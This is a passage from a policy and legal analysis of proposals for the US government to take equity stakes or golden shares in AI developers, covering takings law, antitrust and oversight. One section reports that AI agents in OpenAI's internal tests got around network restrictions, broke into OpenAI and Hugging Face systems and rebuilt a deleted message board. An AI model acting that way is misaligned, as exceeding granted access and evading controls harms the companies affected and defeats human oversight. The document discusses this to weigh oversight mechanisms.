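Even with a perfect definition, a compulsory stake would miss foreign developers. An American government that owned half of every American developer would still have no say in how DeepSeek or Moonshot tests its models. Other governments are investing in their own developers. Britain launched a £500 million fund for AI companies in 2026, and the Congressional Research Service notes that Chinese state investments often come with rights over companies' decisions.

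American customers could also turn to these models when domestic developers withheld theirs. They might not have to buy anything from China, since an American company can turn a published Chinese model into its own product, as Cognition did.

As with Ash and Birch, a lead would leave room for a short delay. If the best foreign models were six months behind the American ones, American developers could all wait three months and still have the better products, but they would fall behind if they waited a year.

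## Would the courts allow a government to take shares without paying?

An American president almost certainly couldn't take shares in AI developers without a law from Congress. Whether Congress could take them without paying depends mostly on whether judges see the measure as a tax, which requires no compensation, or as a taking of property, which does. Judges would probably see Senator Sanders's bill, S. 4825, as a taking if it passed as drafted, though no court has ruled on a tax quite like it.

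### What can a president do alone?

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the government to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him two months later because neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress gave him that power. Under the same rule, a president who ordered Anthropic to issue shares to the Treasury would need a statute that allowed it.

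The Defense Production Act of 1950 once allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953 and repealed it in 2009 (Press, 2026, *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes*). The Act still lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other work and offer suppliers loans, purchases and subsidies. Defence officials have cited it as authority for their recent purchases of shares, but Press finds this unconvincing because the Act never mentions equity and Congress normally has to approve any purchase above $50 million. The White House also asked Congress for a clear power to buy shares in the 2026 defence bill and didn't get it.

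LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* cites a more generous view from the lawyer Peter Harrell, that the government has "colorable", or arguable, authority to take stakes far more often than it used to. But this dispute is about buying shares from willing companies.

The CHIPS Act is even less useful because it funds chip manufacturing. Strada (2025) argues in *The Shareholder President* that no legislation authorised even the Intel stake, though the Justice Department disagrees.

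The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 is another obstacle, because it lets an agency set up or acquire a corporation "to act as an agency" only if a law specifically authorises it. Passively owning a tenth of Intel probably doesn't turn the company into an arm of the government, but owning half of a developer whose directors must pursue public goals might. The government has taken the Act seriously in at least one recent case. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Creation of Natcast Violates the Government Corporation Control Act* concerns Natcast, a nonprofit that ran research under the CHIPS Act. In August 2025, the month of the Intel deal, the Commerce Department called Natcast unlawful and took back its funding.

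Congress may soon give the president clearer powers to take stakes in companies, but not powers that suit AI developers. In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 to approve a bill to renew and amend the Defense Production Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Reason's *Trump Keeps Taking Equity Shares of Private Companies* (2026) reports that the bill would cap the government's stake at 15 percent and cover only companies that can't raise money from private investors on reasonable terms. Anthropic, which had just raised about $94 billion when it listed, wouldn't qualify.

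A president could still press developers to agree to hand over shares. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, doubt that any such deal would be on market terms while the government controls contracts, antitrust cases and approvals. The Supreme Court has limited this kind of bargaining in land-use cases. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), a Florida agency would not let a man build on his land unless he gave up more of it or paid to restore public wetlands elsewhere. The court ruled that such demands must be connected to the harm the project would do and roughly proportionate to it. A demand for 5 percent of OpenAI in return for permission to release a model would fail that test, because taking the shares would not reduce the model's dangers. It isn't clear that judges would apply the test outside land use.

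Illegal deals can also survive because nobody sues. Press points out that companies receiving government money rarely want to challenge the deal, and that outsiders usually have no right to, though he thinks a competitor might be able to challenge a defence contract if the defence department owned part of the winning company. A developer forced to issue shares would have the right to sue.

### The argument that it is a tax

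Congress has much more power than the president here. The case for an equity tax has four premises:

1. Congress can tax companies for carrying on a particular kind of business.
2. It can collect a tax in property instead of cash.
3. New shares are similar enough to money to count as payment of a tax.
4. Issuing them confiscates nothing, because existing shareholders keep every share they had.

There is little doubt that Congress can tax corporations. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld a federal tax on the privilege of doing business as a corporation. A high rate doesn't by itself make a tax unconstitutional, since the top rate of income tax was 94 percent in 1944. The court has said it could strike down a tax so arbitrary that it amounts to confiscation, but it has hardly ever done so.

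The second premise rests on the oyster-shell case, *Leonard v. Earle* (1929). Maryland required oyster packers to give the state a tenth of their empty shells or the equivalent in money, and it used the shells to rebuild its oyster beds. Bearer-Friend and Polcz stress that the court treated the shells as "ordinary articles of commerce", much like cash. But in 2015 the Supreme Court read the case more narrowly, saying that the oysters had belonged to the state and the packers were paying for the privilege of taking them.

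One of the U.S. Senate bill's findings might help with this, because it declares AI "a public resource" built from humanity's books, art and conversations. But the comparison with oysters is weak, because Maryland owned its oysters by law, while individual authors own many of the books. The law professor Ilya Somin objects more broadly in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that nearly everything people make depends on earlier knowledge, so the same reasoning would let the government take a house or a refrigerator.

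The third premise is the weakest, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz call it the most substantial hurdle. They take the fungibility test from *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998). Congress had ordered a company that left coal mining in the 1960s to pay for retired miners' health care. The Supreme Court struck down the order, but five of the nine justices thought a general duty to pay money was not a taking. Demanding a specific thing that money can't easily replace is more likely to be a taking.

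No court has decided whether listed shares are fungible in this sense. Investors treat them almost as cash, which supports treating Anthropic's Class A shares as fungible. That reasoning doesn't cover OpenAI's shares, which aren't listed, or the single Class F share of Anthropic's founders, which the bill would make the company duplicate. Nobody can buy half the votes in a company for the price of a few ordinary shares.

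Congress could fix most of this by setting the tax in dollars and letting each company pay in cash or shares, both of which Maryland's law allowed. The government would then have to value the shares fairly. In *Tyler v. Hennepin County* (2023), the Supreme Court held that officials who seize property for unpaid tax can't keep more than the taxpayer owes. But the richest developers could pay in cash, so the version most likely to survive in court would bring back the coverage gap by leaving the government with no stake in them.

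### The argument that it is a taking

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". Somin's argument against the Sanders plan runs roughly as follows:

1. Shares in a company are private property.
2. The law takes that property from its owners, rather than making them pay a sum of money.
3. Calling this a tax doesn't change it.
4. The government pays nothing, so the law is unconstitutional.

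*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) is the main support for this argument. A federal programme to keep raisin prices up required growers to hand over 47 percent of their crop in one year and 30 percent in the next. The Horne family refused, and the government fined them nearly $700,000. The Supreme Court held that the government had to pay for raisins it took, even though it could lawfully have limited how many the family sold.

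The government had argued that the growers accepted the rule by choosing to sell raisins. The judges replied that selling raisins is not a special privilege. They distinguished an older case, in which pesticide makers had to give up trade secrets for permission to sell their products, because pesticides are dangerous and raisins are a healthy snack. An AI model that can break into computer networks is also dangerous, so it is more like a pesticide than like raisins.

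A smaller percentage wouldn't solve the problem by itself. As Somin notes, the Supreme Court found a taking in *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982) when a New York landlord had to let a cable company put a small box on her roof.

The second premise is the easiest to attack. The growers had fewer raisins after the government took some, whereas new shares, as Bearer-Friend and Polcz put it, "simply" dilute the value of the old ones. But the same argument would also justify a law that made Oak, the imaginary developer with 100 shares, issue 9,900 more. The owners would still have their 100 shares but would own only 1 percent of the company, and a court would probably look at what they had lost.

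The closest real case did not settle the question. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve lent the failing insurer AIG $85 billion, and the government took almost 80 percent of the company as a condition of the loan. A large shareholder, Starr International, sued. In 2015 the trial judge found that the government had no legal right to demand the stake, but awarded no damages, because the shareholders would have lost everything in a bankruptcy. Two years later an appeals court threw out that finding, holding that the dilution had harmed AIG as a whole, so only AIG could sue, and its board had decided not to. An AI developer's board presumably would sue, but it would have to do so before the government's directors filled half its seats.

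Bearer-Friend and Polcz also cite the tax scholar Ari Glogower's list of features that make a demand look like a taking. One is that it falls on particular people instead of a broad group. S. 4825 does fairly well on this point because it also covers companies such as Dell and Nvidia. Limiting it to the five or ten developers of frontier models would make it better safety policy but also a more obvious taking. Another feature is that the demand applies to a particular piece of property, which counts against the bill. The last is that the proceeds go to a narrow purpose, and the bill does better on this point because the money could benefit the whole public.

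A court would probably find that a compulsory 50 percent stake with votes and board seats is a taking. A 5 percent tax paid in listed, non-voting shares would be much more likely to be upheld because it would differ little from a cash tax. It would also give the government no say in how developers behave.

### Must Congress divide the tax among the states?

Even a genuine tax can be unconstitutional if it is "direct" and Congress has not divided it among the states by population. Income taxes have been exempt from this rule since 1913, and excises, which are taxes on activities, only have to be the same throughout the country.

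If this rule applied, an equity tax would be unworkable. West Virginia has about 0.5 percent of the American population, so companies there would have to supply $10 billion of a $2 trillion tax, even though the state has no leading AI developer.

The argument is that taxes on property are direct, that this tax falls on the ownership of companies, and that Congress hasn't divided it by state. The second step is the doubtful one, because a company owes the tax only if it does enough AI business, and the bill calls it an excise on "systemically important AI activity". But a company with $201 million in AI sales would give up the same half as one with $60 billion, so the amount owed depends little on how much AI business a company does. Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede in a footnote that the tax's economic effect will probably make it look like a property tax.

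*Moore v. United States* (2024) left open whether Congress can tax a gain that nobody has yet received. An American couple owned shares in an Indian company that had earned profits but never paid them any. The court upheld a tax on their part of those profits because the company itself had received the income, and it said the decision didn't cover taxes on wealth or holdings. Four justices wrote that an income tax does require someone to have received the gain. Defending the equity tax as an income tax would therefore be risky.

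### What would a compulsory golden share cost?

Congress could instead give the government a golden share in each developer and let it veto the release of any model that fails a safety test. Avi-Yonah considers such a share crucial and regrets that the Bearer-Friend and Polcz plan has none. The government couldn't defend the share as a tax, since it raises no money, but could defend it as regulation. Avi-Yonah draws on the historian William Novak, who shows how American regulators extended public-utility rules from railways to hotels, ice plants and milk.

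The argument for compensation is that control is part of ownership, the veto transfers some control to the state, and the state must pay for what it takes. The second step is the weakest if the veto covers only dangerous releases, because a rule against doing something harmful doesn't normally transfer the owner's property to anyone. For ordinary regulation, courts weigh the financial loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the rule, and owners usually lose. A golden share with a board seat is more likely to require compensation. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that California had taken property from farms by giving union organisers a right to enter them, and a government's right to sit in a company's boardroom is a little like that right of entry.

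If a court ordered payment, it would measure the owners' loss rather than the state's gain. It could compare the share price before and after the law, though other news might move the price too. Comparing the prices of voting and non-voting shares wouldn't help much. Alphabet's usually trade at nearly the same price, but its founders control the votes anyway, so the other shareholders' votes carry little power. Nippon paid US Steel's owners the same $55 a share it had offered before it accepted a golden share, but it also needed the government's permission to buy the company.

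Another way to value the veto is to estimate how often the state would use it. Suppose it delayed one of Oak's models by three months every four years, at a cost of $4.5 billion each time. That averages about $1.1 billion a year. If investors want a 10 percent return, losing that much every year, permanently, would lower Oak's $800 billion value by about $11 billion, or 1.4 percent. The figure could be lower, because lost revenue isn't all profit, or higher if customers never came back. A narrow golden share would still cost far less than the $400 billion for half of Oak, but a veto with no stated limits would be much harder to value.

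### Paying full price for half the industry

Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion at its listing in November, and OpenAI was worth $852 billion in its last funding round before July. A half stake in each would be worth about $1.2 trillion in total.

The AI businesses of Google, Meta and SpaceX have no separate market price. If each were worth $500 billion to $1.5 trillion, which is only a guess, a half stake in all five developers would cost $1.9 trillion to $3.4 trillion. The Washington Examiner's *Don't fall for Bernie Sanders's authoritarian AI power grab* valued a half stake in the top seven AI companies at about $2.5 trillion, before Anthropic's listing. The federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in total revenue in the 2025 financial year.

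The bill would double if the government paid the companies instead of their shareholders. Suppose Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion and issues enough new shares to give the government half. The old shareholders' stake falls to $750 billion, and the government could make up their loss by paying them $750 billion directly. If it paid Anthropic instead, the old shareholders would own only half of the payment, so the government would have to pay $1.5 trillion to make up the same loss. This could matter in practice because, under the AIG ruling, the injured party is the company. Paying Anthropic would also give it an enormous sum to spend on more powerful models.

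Either way, the government would own shares worth what it had paid for them. It would gain votes and a chance of future profits, but it would no longer be transferring wealth from investors to the public, which is the main reason for Sanders's tax.

### Could the president fire the commissioners?

S. 4825 limits the president's power to dismiss commissioners in the same words as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) law. On 29 June 2026, eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill, the Supreme Court struck down that wording in the FTC law by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). The majority held that the president must be free to dismiss officers who exercise executive power.

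The court left room for offices that have no such power, and on the same day it protected the governors of the Federal Reserve in *Trump v. Cook*. That protection may not cover a commission modelled on the Federal Reserve. Cleary Gottlieb's *Humphrey's Executor Overturned* (2026) explains that the exception rests on a long tradition of independent national banks and may be unique.

The commission's lawyers could argue that it only owns and votes shares, as a pension fund does, and can't make rules, bring prosecutions or impose fines. They could add that the federal government owned a fifth of the shares in the early national banks. But the court protected the Federal Reserve, those banks' successor, to keep politics out of monetary policy, in which the commission would have no role. Talking Points Memo quotes Justice Amy Coney Barrett's summary of *Slaughter*, that an agency exercises executive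 power whenever it executes a congressional mandate "against private parties". Voting half the shares of private companies to promote public safety and worker welfare probably fits that description.

If a court struck down the commissioners' protection from dismissal, it would have to decide whether the rest of the law could stand without it. If it could, the president might dismiss any commissioner who voted the shares against the president's wishes. The limit on members from one party would do little to prevent this, because the president could leave the other seats empty. Somin had already warned Sanders's supporters that a future President Trump could control the industry through the fund, and *Slaughter* makes that warning more serious.

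The lists of candidates from congressional leaders are also open to challenge. In 1976 the court ruled that such leaders can't appoint officers who carry out the law, and making the president choose from their lists comes close to letting them do so.

### Northern Rock and the European rule

Britain is still a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, which is separate from the EU and its rules on capital. The convention's first protocol lets a state take possessions in the public interest and under clear laws. It doesn't mention compensation, but the European Court of Human Rights has held that a state must normally pay a sum reasonably related to the property's value, which can be less than the market price. In 1986 the court accepted the compensation terms Britain had set when it nationalised its aircraft and shipbuilding companies, although the owners thought the sums far too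 low.

Shareholders in the mortgage bank Northern Rock received nothing when the UK nationalised it, and the courts allowed this. After customers rushed to withdraw their savings in September 2007, the Bank of England supported the bank with emergency loans, and Parliament nationalised it in February 2008. The law required the valuer to assume that the bank had no public support and had gone into administration, a form of insolvency. On that basis he valued the shares at zero. Shareholders objected that the bank's assets had exceeded its debts and that the assumptions guaranteed a valuation of zero. They lost in the English courts, and in 2012 the human rights court rejected their complaint, accepting that the government didn't have to pay them for value that public support had created.

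The AIG trial judge awarded nothing for a similar reason. A government could use this reasoning if it took over a developer that only public money had kept in business, but not if it took half the shares of a thriving one.

A government could try calling the measure a tax, because Protocol No. 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights leaves states wide freedom to collect taxes. But that freedom has limits, and in 2013 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Hungary for taxing part of a dismissed civil servant's severance pay at 98 percent.

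## Would a stake in every developer let the government set one safety rule for all?

Suppose Congress gives the government a stake in every American developer and the courts uphold the law. The five imaginary developers, Ash, Birch, Cedar, Elm and Oak, have again finished models with the same dangerous flaw, but now all five wait three months while engineers fix it. Each still loses the $3 billion its new model would have earned, but none loses customers to a domestic competitor, so the delay costs Ash $3 billion instead of $4.5 billion. If the repairs work, the 9.6 percent chance of a serious accident falls to zero.

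To impose a common delay, the government would need enough power inside each company to stop a release, and permission to use that power the same way at five competitors.

### What each kind of stake could stop

| Stake in every developer | Voting power | When a company wants to train or release a model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 percent, as OpenAI offered | 5 percent at most | The government can object, like any small shareholder |
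| 10 percent on Intel's terms | Mostly promised to the board | The government has agreed to support the directors who decide |
| 50 percent, as in S. 4825 | Half, or more if other owners don't vote | The government can stop it if its directors control the board |
| Golden share | None on ordinary matters | The government can refuse if the decision is on the list |

Small stakes don't add up across companies. A government that owned 5 percent of all five developers would still lose 95 to 5 at each one if the other owners disagreed. A 10 percent stake on the same terms as the government's stake in Intel could even make safety rules harder to introduce, because the government would normally have to vote against a shareholder proposal for more testing if the board opposed it.

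Senator Sanders wants much more than this. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* quotes him saying that votes and board seats would let the government "block decisions that hurt our citizens and push for policies that help them".

### Half the votes could win every seat on the board

After a 50 percent tax, Oak has 200 shares, of which the government owns 100. Suppose the government proposes a stricter safety policy at the annual meeting. If every private owner votes against it, the result is 100 to 100 and the proposal fails. But the proposal passes if even one private share goes unvoted, and if a fifth of them do, it passes by 100 to 80. At big listed companies, some shares almost always go unvoted because many small investors ignore the ballot.

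Winning that vote might not stop a release, because the board runs the business. The election of directors matters more, and it follows a different rule. Under Delaware's default, the candidates with the most votes win, and every owner can vote for a candidate for each open seat. If the government had 100 votes and its opponents had 80, its candidates would win every seat up for election. If each side had 100, the old directors would stay, and a court might have to appoint someone to break the deadlock.

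The U.S. Senate bill requires its commission to elect as many directors as its shares allow, possibly the whole board. A 50% stake could therefore lead to either deadlock or complete government control, depending on how many other investors vote. Congress could avoid this by giving the government a fixed number of seats.

Seven people, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, own the company's single Class F share through Founder LLC, according to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026). The share lets them choose three of the seven directors, reports 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article. If the government got a second Class F share and half of all other shares, it would have half of the general vote, the founders a quarter, and everyone else a quarter. The founders could then force a tie at best, and only if every other private owner voted with them.

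### The case for a golden share

Avi-Yonah wants the government to hold a share designed for control instead of ordinary shares. He thinks the main reason to tax companies is to help the government regulate them, and that the limited governance rights in Bearer-Friend and Polcz's plan are too weak for this.

He compares this with the way Britain regulates its privatised utilities, but the comparison is doubtful because Britain left the utilities' prices and water quality to regulators. The voting arithmetic supports his conclusion better. A veto works however many investors turn up to vote, and the government doesn't have to take over a board to use it.

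Nobody seems to have published the full terms of a golden share for AI. The table shows one possible version, which the law would apply identically to every developer. The share would give the government no income and no ordinary votes.

| Decision that needs consent | Notice | Grounds for refusal | If officials miss the deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start a training run of more than 10²⁷ operations | 30 days | No adequate plan to protect the model from theft or to halt the run | The company may start |
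| Release a model from such a run, or use it widely inside the company | 21 days | The model fails a published test for dangerous abilities | The company may go ahead on its own servers |
| Move the model's weights abroad or publish them | 60 days | The recipient can't protect them, or the model is too dangerous to publish | The weights stay where they are |
| Weaken the company's safety policy | 30 days | The change removes a safeguard without an equally good replacement | The old policy stays |

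The compute threshold, which is a hundred times the one in S. 4825, is only an example. Just Security suggests giving similar powers to an ordinary regulator, which could license large training runs and pause the use of models that exceed defined limits.

The entries in the last column differ by decision because a company can switch off a model on its own servers but can't recall published weights. Declaring an act void, as US Steel's charter does, would therefore be almost useless after publication, so a developer would need to face large fines or a court order beforehand.

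### Could officials use it well?

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that anyone responsible for stopping a dangerous system needs information, authority, independence and time. The draft share gives officials authority, but the other three are harder to write into a company's charter.

A golden share doesn't by itself give its holder information about what happens inside a company. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how, between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July. An official who relied on OpenAI's reports would have known even less than the engineers did. The agents were also still in training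 and testing, so a veto over public releases would not have covered them.

Inspectors inside the companies would help more. In September Amodei promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same commitment. The draft could require every developer to provide this access.

Officials might also struggle to review every request in time. If five developers each asked for ten approvals a year and each review took two weeks, officials would have 100 weeks of work a year, enough to occupy two teams for nearly the whole year. A longer queue would slow the whole industry, or make the veto a formality if companies could go ahead after a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises this problem about a proposed framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI),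 a federal testing body, would evaluate models before release. Developers could release a model if CAISI didn't finish in time, so the rule would work only as well as CAISI's staff and tools allowed.

No review period would be short enough for some emergencies. After OpenAI deleted a message board that its agents had built, the agents built another within days of the tests restarting. Consent rights suit decisions that a company plans in advance, but during an incident someone inside the company has to be able to stop the system at once.

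Officials would also need to know as much as the people they were checking, and few people do. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked for the US government at CAISI, has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI. Expertise like his can be useful there too, but the government then has to find someone else who has it.

Even a well-informed official could only block Oak's new model, and Oak could then leave the flaw unrepaired and work on something else. The official couldn't use the veto to make Oak hire safety researchers, invent a better test or share a discovery with Elm. The veto also wouldn't cover a flaw that testers found after the release. Lawyers could close that gap with a clause like US Steel's on trade cases, requiring the government's consent to keep a model on sale for more than three days after it failed a government test.

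Developers would also look for ways around the list. Oak could stop a training run at 9 × 10²⁶ operations, then improve the model with other methods. Officials would have to keep revising the list, and if each revision needed a company's consent, the company could refuse. If the share were created by law, Congress could let an agency update the terms without the company's consent.

### Vetoes that already exist

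The OpenAI Foundation already has the sort of veto that the draft would give the government. According to the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), the foundation can remove OpenAI's directors and keeps the sole power to appoint them for as long as it holds its special Class N stock in the company.

The foundation can also halt the release of a model, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which criticizes the restructuring. The foundation's powers go further than a veto. Its Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce risks, and directors must consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety and security, according to a later update by Not For Private Gain (2026).

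Neither California nor Delaware owned shares in OpenAI. Their attorneys general got 20 concessions, including these, before agreeing not to object to its restructuring in 2025. As with US Steel, the governments had leverage because a company wanted their cooperation. The states gave the veto to a foundation, so they still depend on its judgment.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose some of the company's directors but has no direct power to block individual releases. Its Class T share originally let it choose one of five directors, with more to follow, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It now chooses four of seven. Trustees who object to a release can try to persuade those directors or replace them, which is slower than refusing consent.

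There is also a check on the trust. 凤凰网 reports that when the trust fills one of its four board seats, or removes that director without cause, the board's nominating committee can reject the decision and put it to a vote of employees. Most of those employees own stock, though they may also care deeply about safety. Before the listing, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found nothing in the company's charter that would let other shareholders overrule the trust. The trust's own agreement isn't public, and it may include a way to dissolve the trust.

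A state golden share would fit fairly easily beside these arrangements. A new OpenAI model would need approval from both the government and the foundation, so the government couldn't use its share to force a release that the foundation had blocked.

A 50 percent stake would fit much less well. Read literally, S. 4825 would give the government as many Class N shares as the foundation has, so the foundation would no longer have sole power to choose directors. At Anthropic, the government could also block the trust's choice of directors, in which case the current directors might stay. In both companies, the bill would weaken a private safety body to create a public one. That could improve safety if the public body had better judgment, but Congress would give up some protection against a bad government.

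It is hard to tell how well either private body works. Rosenbacke and colleagues regard a power to stop something as "a claim, not a fact" until someone has used or tested it. There seems to be no public report that OpenAI's committee has halted a release.

### Would a common pause be legal?

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that the industry must improve its most capable models more slowly. Altman agreed, and Elon Musk replied that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but thought the details still needed work. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the leaders of the largest laboratories said none of them could slow down alone. An owner with power at every company might seem able to slow them all together.

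S. 4825 would make it harder to set one safety rule for every developer through public stakes, because it forbids the commission to use its rights in competing companies in any way that "coordinates, or has the effect of coordinating, the competitive conduct of such companies". The bill does free the public's directors to promote safety "even where doing so conflicts with the financial interests of the company". It also protects them from lawsuits over that choice, so a public director could vote to delay a profitable model without fear of being sued by the other shareholders.

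A three-month pause at all five developers would probably break that second clause. Developers compete partly by releasing better models sooner, so setting a common release date coordinates how they compete. A good motive wouldn't help, because the clause covers effects as well as intentions. The protection from lawsuits wouldn't help much either, because it covers complaints that directors put public goals first, not complaints that the commission coordinated competitors.

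The commission's lawyers could argue that "competitive conduct" means things like prices and customers. They could add that Congress wouldn't list public safety as a goal and then ban an obvious way to pursue it. The clause also mentions only the commission, so directors on five boards might each decide to pause without breaking it. But a judge might doubt that the directors had decided independently, since the commission would have chosen them all and told them to pursue the same goals.

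The legally safest vote would be to delay a single model that had failed a test. Requiring every company to use the same published test would probably also be lawful, since each result would depend on that company's own model. A pause on safe and unsafe models alike would be the hardest to defend, and it is also the measure for which the government most needs a stake in every developer. Congress could solve this problem by adding an exception for safety measures.

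Without such an exception, the companies would still risk violating antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially strict when competitors agree to limit what they sell. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices led to dangerous work. Courts would probably reject a similar defence from AI developers that agreed to hold back products.

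The government is probably safe from such a lawsuit. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that nobody could sue the Postal Service under the antitrust laws because it was part of the federal government, and the commission would be part of the Treasury. The developers wouldn't share that immunity. In 1940 the court ruled against oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, and said tacit approval from federal officials would not have excused them. A developer that joined a pause at the request of its public directors would want a law that clearly authorised the pause.

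AI developers risk lawsuits even without a public owner. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press. They allege that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety.

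The subscribers have to show that the companies agreed with each other, and similar public statements aren't enough by themselves. If the same owner had directors on every board and all the companies paused in the same week, later plaintiffs could more easily argue that there was a common plan.

### Do shared owners weaken competition?

Economists have studied whether companies compete less when the same investors own them. In the best-known study, published in 2018, José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu looked at American airlines. Large fund managers often owned shares in several airlines that flew the same routes. An investor who owns shares in two competing airlines gains little when one takes passengers from the other by cutting fares. The study found that fares were about 3 to 7 percent higher than they would have been with separate owners.

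In 2022, Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone challenged the finding that shared ownership of airlines raises fares. The original measure of shared ownership also depended on each airline's share of passengers on a route, which can move with fares for other reasons. When they separated the two, they found that market shares, rather than ownership, explained the link with fares. The original results also depended on how much control shareholders had while an airline was bankrupt. The criticism is serious, and the airline evidence alone doesn't settle whether small shared stakes raise prices.

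Critics also ask how a fund manager with perhaps 5 percent of an airline would persuade it to raise the fare on a particular route. That objection is much weaker for a government with half the votes and its own directors at every AI developer. If customers moved from Ash to Cedar, the government would lose half the profit from them at Ash and gain half at Cedar. It would therefore have less reason to rush a model's release, but also to object if both companies charged too much.

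This is a strong reason for some version of the no-coordination clause. A better version would distinguish limits on dangerous models from agreements on prices.

### When the regulator also owns the companies

As a part-owner, the government would share the cost of any caution it imposed. The three-month delay would cost the five developers $15 billion in revenue. If the delay lowered AI share prices, voters would also notice smaller annual payments to their households under S. 4825.

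Avi-Yonah quotes former CHIPS Act officials who asked whether policymakers with Intel stock would act "as national stewards or as corporate shareholders". Huddleston and DeHaven, of the Cato Institute, worry that a regulator might hesitate to enforce a rule that lowers the value of the government's stake. Avi-Yonah thinks the need for Congress to pass a law reduces this conflict of interest somewhat. He adds that ownership could also push the government to enforce safety rules, since voters may blame a part-owner for failing to prevent a disaster.

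Pollution and water rules in the United States provide some evidence. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared publicly and privately owned facilities that did similar work: 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. They allowed for differences such as size, location and past violations.

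| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones |
| --- | --- |
| Any violation of air rules in a year | About 9 percent more likely |
| Serious violation of air rules | About 20 percent more likely |
| Violations of drinking-water health rules | About 14 percent more |
| Failures to test or report water quality | About 29 percent more |
| Fine after a violation of air rules | About 20 percent less likely |

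Some of these differences are small in absolute terms. About 11 percent of the plants and hospitals broke an air rule in a given year, and public ownership raised that share by about one percentage point. When the study included every large source of air pollution, the gap in violations was no longer statistically significant. Two other measures of leniency, including formal action against water utilities, pointed in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

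Konisky and Teodoro suggest several reasons for the gap. A public water utility may need political approval to raise money for repairs, whereas a private company can often pass the cost to customers. A fine on a public body falls on the people it serves, and the regulator can't credibly threaten to close it. Public bodies also have political allies. For example, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over a dam that endangered a protected fish, then got Congress to exempt the dam.

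Part of this would carry over to AI. A half-owned developer could still raise money from customers, so it would have less reason than a town's water utility to skimp on compliance. But the government would bear half of any fine through its stake, and a company that sent money to every household would have many supporters in Congress.

A later study by the economists Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson examined water pollution at 2,515 facilities in six states. According to the Institute for Policy & Social Research's summary, *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, enforcement against government-owned facilities reduced later violations, but the study found no significant effect at private ones. Town sewage plants polluted more than private facilities, but regulators punished them more often. Other public facilities, such as hospitals and power plants, polluted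 less.

So public ownership doesn't always make regulators lenient. In all these cases, though, the government owned the facilities outright and didn't expect them to make a large profit. A half stake in a very profitable industry would probably create a stronger temptation to be lenient. A separate regulator would help, and so would a golden share that pays no income, since its holder would lose no money by refusing a release. But such a holder might refuse too often, because officials get blamed for accidents but rarely for useful products that never appeared.

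### Political misuse

R Street, a free-market think tank, argues that governments reliably misuse even small stakes. In 2015 Renault's board proposed a resolution to keep one vote per share. The French government, which benefited from a law giving long-term shareholders double votes, spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake temporarily from 15 to almost 20 percent and blocked the resolution. R Street calls this the weaponisation of a golden share, but France used ordinary shares. The episode is better evidence that a government willing to buy more shares can defeat a company's board with almost a fifth of the stock.

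R Street's other examples are less convincing. The German government kept a large stake in Deutsche Telekom, and the country fell behind some of its neighbours in fast internet, but many other things could explain that. When Airbus's A380 airliner ran more than two years late, French and German leaders argued about which country should lose jobs. Airbus still became a successful competitor to Boeing, as R Street concedes.

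The most serious warning is that a government might use its stake in an AI developer to influence what hundreds of millions of users read about an election. R Street fears that officials would pressure developers to change their models' answers, and Huddleston and DeHaven think officials might limit criticism of the government. Huddleston and DeHaven also ask whether ownership would give officials a way to get users' data. A law that created public directors should therefore keep users' conversations out of the records those directors can inspect.

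Supporters can reply that the government doesn't need shares to put pressure on a developer. Huddleston and DeHaven themselves describe how the government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to change its product for the Pentagon. This example weakens the argument that ownership would create the danger, but it hardly makes it wise to give the government board seats as well.

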